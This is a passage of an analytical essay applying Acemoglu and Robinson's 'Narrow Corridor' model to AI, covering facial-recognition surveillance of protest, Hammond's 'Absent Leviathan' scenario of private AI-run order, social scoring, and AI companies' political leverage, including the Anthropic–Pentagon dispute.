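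Acemoglu and Robinson's mathematical model gives a rough idea of why this loss could be so serious, although they have not used it this way. Suppose that state and society both have the maximum capacity of 1. If AI makes it easier for the state to build power, nothing changes, because the state is already at its ceiling and society still invests enough to maintain its own capacity. But suppose AI makes it harder for society to build power, because strikes and tax revolts have lost their force. In the published simulation, a society evenly matched with the state invests 1/6.5, or about 0.15, and loses 0.10 to depreciation. If the effort needed for a given investment rises by a factor *k*, society invests 1/(6.5*k*), which is less than 0.10 once *k* exceeds about 1.54. Society then falls behind the state and invests even less, until its capacity reaches zero.

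Lowering the state's costs can still upset the balance in a country further from the ceiling. If both sides start at 0.5 and only the state's costs fall, to a third of their old level, society again ends at zero. The exact figures mean little because the simulation's values are arbitrary, but the results suggest that a strong society could withstand a more efficient state and still be vulnerable to losing its own leverage.

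History gives some reasons to doubt that a state's dependence on its people keeps them free. The Chinese state depended on the farmers of Huaidian for grain in 1959, and a third of the commune's inhabitants died anyway. Slave owners also depended on slaves. Being needed protects people only if they can refuse to cooperate. A state's independence from its taxpayers also does not always end their freedom. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong democratic institutions. A country that automated its economy before building such institutions might be more like the other oil states.

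The obvious remedy for lost wages is for the state to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this gives the state economic leverage over its citizens just when they have lost theirs over the state. If officials could stop the payments at will, citizens would be in the position of Pettit's debtor. They would be much safer if courts would enforce the payments against the government, as long as the courts remained independent.

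### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) measured AI's use against dissent in China by matching news records of local unrest with government purchases of facial recognition. According to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, they found 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 and examined almost 3 million contracts. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police and other public security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly beforehand, so the police seem to have been reacting to protests rather than preparing for them.

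It is harder to tell whether the technology worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so comparing prefectures with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of 18 weather variables that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. Then they checked whether weather that favoured protest led to less protest in places that had already bought a lot of AI than in places that had not.

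A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by half or more. Cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by other government departments also made no difference, which counts against the idea that modern, well-run prefectures were simply calmer.

The weather is random, but the amount of AI in each prefecture is not, and the police may have taken other measures in the same places. The main estimate is also imprecise, reaching statistical significance only at the 10% level in the baseline version and at the 5% level with the full set of controls. The result supports the narrow conclusion that facial recognition adds to what the police could already do. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

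They also found that a year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, a state that needs fewer people to keep order. Within two years of a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a supplier had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary commercial customers, and such firms became three times as likely to start exporting. This was a one-sided Red Queen effect, in which protest led to a stronger state and better surveillance products but brought protesters no comparable gain.

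More recent work covers more countries but measures less. Beridze's German-language report on Russian surveillance software in Georgia, *Wie russische Überwachungssoftware die georgische Zivilgesellschaft unterdrückt* (June 2026), describes protests that had taken place in Tbilisi every evening for almost 580 days. He writes that the government broke the movement with physical violence, facial recognition and a network of AI-supported cameras, although hundreds of people were still turning out each night. His account doesn't show how much the cameras contributed beyond the physical violence.

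Chatbots can help with surveillance too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes how OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media and to draft promotional material for it. The material explained how the tool's findings might reach Chinese embassies and intelligence agents monitoring protests abroad.

Several of the new cases come from countries with competitive elections. Mushro (2026), in *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent*, says that the French government responded to blockades by students and yellow-vest protesters by using spyware on organisers' phones, app takedowns and cameras that scan crowds for possible violence. In the United States, the company Flock sells cameras that read licence plates. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, warns that the system can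 also track dissenters. Both articles are opinion pieces, but they fit the argument in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) that AI greatly reduces the money and labour needed for surveillance, and that authoritarian practices are not confined to authoritarian states.

In India, society is pushing back. Inzamam and Kar (2026), in *In Modi’s India, somebody is always watching*, report that the government is using AI and other surveillance technology to suppress student protests. A public-interest case in the Delhi High Court now challenges police surveillance at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in the capital. India has no dedicated law on facial recognition, as Kava and Karunakaran note in *Explained*, so the judges have little specific law to guide them. The lawsuit is the kind of response that the Red Queen effect requires, but the police were already using the technology when it began.

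### Can AI strengthen society too?

Bullock and colleagues think AI can also strengthen society. They point to Community Notes, a working system on the social network X that lets users add corrections or context to other people's posts. Its algorithm favours notes supported by people from different ends of the political spectrum, and anyone can inspect its code. They also imagine personal AI agents that negotiate and coordinate for their owners, and public consultations that take in the views of millions. New privacy technology could let an agency analyse encrypted data without seeing its contents, or confirm one fact about a person without learning the rest.

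Some of these tools would give people a voice without giving them power. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could answer consultations or vote for them. They suggest that a twin might be a reasonable proxy if it represented someone accurately in 99% of cases. But a twin can't go on strike or join a protest. Bullock and colleagues also suggest that an AGI system could draft and rank the proposals, but whoever controlled that system would then choose the questions. Predicting how each citizen would vote would also make people more legible, which would help a government find its opponents. They themselves worry about manipulation, inaccuracy and the loss of dignity when people hand over their part in democracy.

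Privacy technology offers firmer protection because it limits what the state can find out. But the proposed version would allow "authorized privacy piercing" in well-defined circumstances, and a government that could redefine those circumstances could see whatever it wanted. Community Notes is limited in a different way, because it is a check on what people post and lasts only as long as the company chooses to run it.

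Based on these hopes and fears, they recommend that governments support privacy technology and research into how AI systems reach decisions, keep human officials working alongside AI, make automated agencies answer to elected politicians, and build safeguards into digital consultation. They also recommend that governments rehearse possible crises and try out new institutions on a small scale before they need them.

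Most of these recommendations ask the state to restrain itself, which Acemoglu and Robinson would distrust. They illustrate the problem with the Epic of Gilgamesh, in which the king of Uruk abuses his subjects and the gods create Enkidu, a man of equal strength, to restrain him. The two fight, become friends and start conspiring together. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that checks and balances imposed from above generally fail unless society keeps watch. A human overseer who owes his job to the agency he oversees could end up colluding with it, as Enkidu did with the king. The recommendations would probably fail wherever courts, journalists, unions and opposition parties were too weak to discover a breach and hold the government accountable for it.

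*The Digital Gorilla* by Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), which lists *The Narrow Corridor* among its references, has the same weakness. They treat advanced AI as a fourth actor beside people, the state and enterprises, and propose checks and balances among all four. They acknowledge that their design depends on the institutions of a liberal democracy. It therefore offers little to people already living under a despotic state.

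Competition is another threat. Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI's role in important decisions, but they expect companies and governments to evade any limit that burdens them heavily. Countries that adopted such limits could also fall behind those that did not. Kulveit and colleagues regard the limits mostly as stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the gradual loss of human influence.

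### Acemoglu and Robinson's later views on AI

Most of the two men's comments on AI since 2019 are Acemoglu's, and they are mostly about work. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) summarises his position. He thinks developers have put too much effort into replacing workers and too little into helping them, and he criticises "so-so automation", which takes over people's jobs without raising productivity much. Beraja and colleagues also cite a 2021 work of his among those suggesting that AI could be especially good at strengthening autocrats' control.

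The link to democracy is clearer in a book Acemoglu wrote with the economist Simon Johnson. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) quotes the book's explanation of why ordinary people eventually shared in the gains of industrialisation. Citizens and workers organised, challenged elites' choices about technology, and forced elites to share the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson want developers to pursue "machine usefulness", meaning AI that complements what people do.

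If Kulveit and colleagues are right about dependence, this economic advice is also political advice, though the connection is again an inference. Employers and governments still need workers whom AI makes more productive, but workers lose a source of power when AI replaces them. The workers who forced earlier elites to share could stop production, which workers cannot do once AI has replaced them. Workers would therefore have to win the argument about what kind of AI to build while their labour still mattered.

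## How AI could weaken the state and create new private rules

A government can also lose control because everyone else adopts AI faster than it does. Bullock and colleagues see this as the opposite danger to despotism and call it the Absent Leviathan, the book's term. Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had already developed the idea in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. He expects liberal governments to shrink while private organisations take over much of the surveillance and regulation of daily life.

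### How a liberal state could lose its grip

The scenario begins with companies adopting AI faster than government agencies can. A company can adopt a new model as soon as it saves money, but an American agency may first have to deal with procurement rules, court challenges and union protests. Even an agency that has the technology may not act on what it finds. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose software identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear procedure for what to do next, so it followed up slowly and inconsistently.

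The third essay of *AI and Leviathan* imagines the decades to 2045, when people and companies do more than officials can track. AI accountants route income through convoluted partnerships, and the tax authority audits a shrinking share of returns. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and agencies enforce only a small fraction of their rules.

Hammond imagines people then turning away from public services. They take disputes to private arbitration, where an AI judge can read all the evidence and rule in an afternoon. Shoppers trust platforms that check products automatically more than they trust government inspectors. Parents leave the public schools, and neighbourhoods buy their own drones and facial-recognition cameras. Each choice may be sensible, but people who no longer use public services have less reason to pay for them or to respect the government that runs them.

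Hammond draws on the economist Ronald Coase to explain why private order might work. Coase argued that companies exist because it is often cheaper to give orders to employees than to find, bargain with and monitor contractors. Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. A factory and the thousands of people who breathe its smoke could in theory agree on a price for the pollution, but they would never finish negotiating, so the government taxes the factory. If AI agents could negotiate and enforce such deals cheaply, as Bullock and colleagues also suggest, people would need the government for fewer things.

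Constitutional rights could also push surveillance into private hands. Hammond assumes that prosecutors would need the consent of the accused to use an AI lie detector that was right 99.999% of the time, because the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against self-incrimination. Most private organisations would not need consent. A federal law stops employers from compelling lie-detector tests, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce it once employers could test people by secretly recording their faces. Private surveillance may weaken the state less than he expects, because governments can buy or demand what companies collect. American police forces, for example, already use Flock's licence-plate cameras.

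Some of Hammond's own evidence also suggests that new technology can strengthen the state. He cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the US federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. Railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times, which helped the economists isolate the effect of better communication. They found that the bureaucracy grew partly because politicians could monitor distant officials. AI could give the same ability to a government willing to adopt it. Hammond's forecast therefore applies to governments that are slow to adapt, and he presents it as what will happen if the American government barely changes.

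Weak enforcement would also help people who mean harm. Bullock and colleagues mention insurgencies and election interference. *The Shattered Leviathan* (2026), a reply to their paper, adds groups that want to destroy institutions rather than control them. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people in 1995. Threats of punishment may not deter such groups. *The Shattered Leviathan* considers monitoring what everyone asks AI systems and vetting the beliefs of people who oversee AI systems, but warns that these measures could lead to a Despotic Leviathan.

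In Hammond's scenario, which he describes as informed speculation, many American cities have become company towns by the 2040s. Checkpoints scan entering cars for contraband and record who is inside. Few people leave without private security, and people in the countryside risk attack by militias and drug cartels. The danger outside these towns is like the one that drove Akan villagers to attach themselves to a chief.

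### Would private order be a cage of norms?

No writer seems to have applied the phrase "cage of norms" to AI. Hammond comes close when he hopes that a new social contract will be "far more Swiss than Pashtun", but he is contrasting Switzerland's orderly decentralisation with Afghanistan's weak state. Others have expressed similar ideas without the phrase. In *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers*, an article for the website Marxist Sociology, Hatim Rahman argues that workers are in a cage because they cannot reliably find out how a platform uses their data to control their success. Huq (2025) reports the argument, in *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*, that social media companies' power over their users may be "a species of domination", even if the users' behaviour never changes.

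We can therefore only infer whether private order would be a cage in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense. Their account suggests four tests: whether the rules keep order without the state, are enforced by exclusion, favour the powerful, and are hard to leave behind. Ride-hailing is a useful case because Hammond treats Uber and Lyft as an early example of private government, with "inbuilt social credit scores".

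Ride-hailing passengers and drivers rate each other after a trip, which gives both a reason to behave. Cities once relied more on licensing to ensure good behavior. Hammond writes that taxis' share of trips in markets such as New York fell from about 90% to 10% in five years, and that private platforms replaced a public commission in governing the market. He overstates the change, because New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission also licenses Uber and Lyft drivers and has set minimum pay for them since 2019. Unlike Akan norms, the ratings keep order alongside the state.

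The app can enforce its rules by exclusion, removing a driver whose average rating falls too low. This penalty affects less of a person's life than the one in *The Narrow Corridor*, where a community could cut off a whole family from everyone's support. The driver loses an income but keeps his friends and the protection of the police.

The rules favour the company most, because it decides how to calculate the score and where to set the cut-off. Passengers have a smaller advantage, because a bad rating may mean a longer wait for them but can put a driver out of work. The driver has reason to laugh at a drunk passenger's insults and apologise for the traffic. He can't know whether a passenger means to complain, so he watches the passenger's mood and flatters him, much as Pettit describes. If the company keeps its formula secret, the driver also can't tell how much one bad trip will matter.

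Hammond defends private rules on the grounds that people who dislike them "can always move, quit, or leave". A driver can switch from Uber to Lyft, although he has to build up a new rating. But leaving helps only if the next company judges him differently. Suppose ten landlords each reject 30% of applicants, for unrelated reasons. The chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. If they all buy the same AI-generated score and use the same cut-off, the chance is 30%. Real landlords fall in between because they worry about similar things, but a shared score moves them towards the second case. If that score included ride-hailing ratings, a bad rating from a rude passenger could limit where a driver can live.

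Hammond expects competition to protect people, because organisations will offer different combinations of rights and services to attract them. This works best for the people organisations want to attract, and worst for people with low scores. His scenario also undermines this defence, because people could hardly leave a company town while militias roam the countryside. A company town of this kind would pass all four tests, whereas ride-hailing today clearly passes only those on exclusion and power.

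### Rules that somebody wrote

The comparison with the cage is weakest on where the rules come from. Acemoglu and Robinson write that norms are "not chosen by anybody", but companies write and revise the rules for their AI models. OpenAI publishes a document describing how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced that the company had reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The document affects people only through what the models will do for them, but it has an author and a date, and readers can compare it with earlier versions.

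This should make such rules easier to contest. Bwanikwa's father had nobody to petition about the custom under which he lost his daughter. Users, journalists and legislators can press OpenAI to change a sentence, and the company could do so in a day, while a custom may take generations to fade. But OpenAI can also change it without asking them. The October revision removed much of the detailed style guidance because OpenAI thinks more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. Judgment may produce better answers, but a user who feels a model has treated her unfairly may find it harder to identify the rule it broke.

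Knowing who wrote a rule is also little help if the same party hears the appeals. The book's account of the American frontier gives a crude example of private justice. In January 1868, three men arrested for theft in Cheyenne, Wyoming, were released on bail. By the next morning, vigilantes had tied them together with a sign warning that the next case would go "up a tree". A day later, the vigilantes hanged three other men. Hammond's AI judges would presumably weigh evidence far more carefully, but they would also act quickly. If a company chose the judge and wrote the rules, a customer would have good reason to want a public court to review the decision.

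### How governments can use social pressure

Private rules can serve the state instead of competing with it. Lemieux argued that rulers often enforce the customs they inherit, but they can also get neighbours to enforce new demands. In 1963 Fengqiao, a district in China's Zhejiang province, carried out one of Mao's political campaigns without arresting anyone. Residents publicly monitored their neighbours, reported on them and helped to "reeducate" them. Fifty years later, Xi Jinping praised the "Fengqiao experience" and urged Communist Party officials to follow it. As in the cage of norms, the pressure came from other members of society, but the party decided what they should punish.

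The economist Jean Tirole modelled a digital version of such a cage in *Digital Dystopia* (2021). People in his model want others to think well of them. If a government publishes a single score that combines honesty and helpfulness with political loyalty, nobody can tell whether a person with a low score is a cheat or a dissident. People avoid low scorers either way, so they punish dissent even if they have no interest in politics. If the score also depends on a person's friends, people drop friends who might lower it. Tirole found that these methods work best where social ties are weak, presumably because people who know someone well don't need a score to judge them. A scoring system could restrict people who hardly know one another, unlike the Akan cage, which depended on strong ties between kin.

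An Absent Leviathan could prepare the way for a despotic one, because governments could adopt tools that already exist. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, found that the technologies for regulating a society by algorithm, including reputation systems and social scoring, were already available and that most had started out in business. A government that had let private companies score everyone could later take over the scores. Hammond expects governments to be tempted by totalitarian controls once they realise that AI threatens their sovereignty.

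### When norms disappear

AI might also destroy norms that people depend on. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, explores an unlikely but catastrophic outcome in which human-level AI "tears the social fabric". Like Kulveit and colleagues, he thinks AI could end elites' dependence on other people. The rich could then retreat into "isolated palace households", and institutions that rest on empathy, national identity and mutual dependence would break. People might also put less effort into learning, because they would compete with machines and have fewer successful people to learn from. He thinks the closest precedent is the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism.

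Applying this to the cage is again an inference, but it suggests that people might lose protection while they still had to obey. An Akan chief had reason to protect his followers because he needed them. A chief with robot guards could keep his power and neglect his duties, or abandon his followers altogether. If he abandoned them, they would be free only in the way Goi was, with nobody to protect them.

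The colonial comparison is loose, since colonised peoples also lost land and lives to conquest and disease. Some customs are worth losing, including the one that enslaved Bwanikwa. But people who lose the protection of custom need protection from something else. Acemoglu and Robinson think a shackled state can provide it, but in Hammond's scenario that state would be failing at the same time.

### Where do AI companies belong?

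An AI company does not fit easily on either axis of Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram. It is outside the government, so it could count as part of society. But if it became powerful enough to ignore both officials and voters, society would look stronger on the diagram even though most people had become weaker.

Acemoglu himself worries about these companies. In Granados's interview *Daron Acemoglu* (2025), he said that no companies had ever been as powerful as the big technology firms. In an article quoted in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu asked whose objectives AI would serve, given how much political influence and wealth its leaders had gained. The economist Roger Myerson has a related concern. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he warns that AI could concentrate global power and undermine vital political institutions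 unless countries reinforce their local foundations.

Carvalho expects the leading AI companies to become political actors. They could harm a business they disliked, or do to a country what a national strike does, by withholding AI that others rely on. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, workers would be losing this kind of power at the same time. Carvalho also expects security concerns to draw AI companies into partnerships with the state, which would make it even harder to say whether they belong on the axis of state power or the axis of society's power.

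A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the problem. Anthropic sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a danger to security.

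In August a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, as The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

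If Anthropic is part of society, its refusal looks like the resistance that keeps a country in the corridor. A state has more trouble monitoring its citizens if its suppliers won't help. But no voter chose Anthropic's conditions, and an army that depends on a supplier's software has reason to worry about the supplier's power over it. Another company could use the same leverage for a worse cause. The American state was also able to penalise a leading AI company over the terms of a contract, which counts against the idea that it is already becoming absent. However, the Pentagon was seeking the technology from a private company, which fits Hammond's prediction that the state would increasingly borrow its capacity from the private sector.
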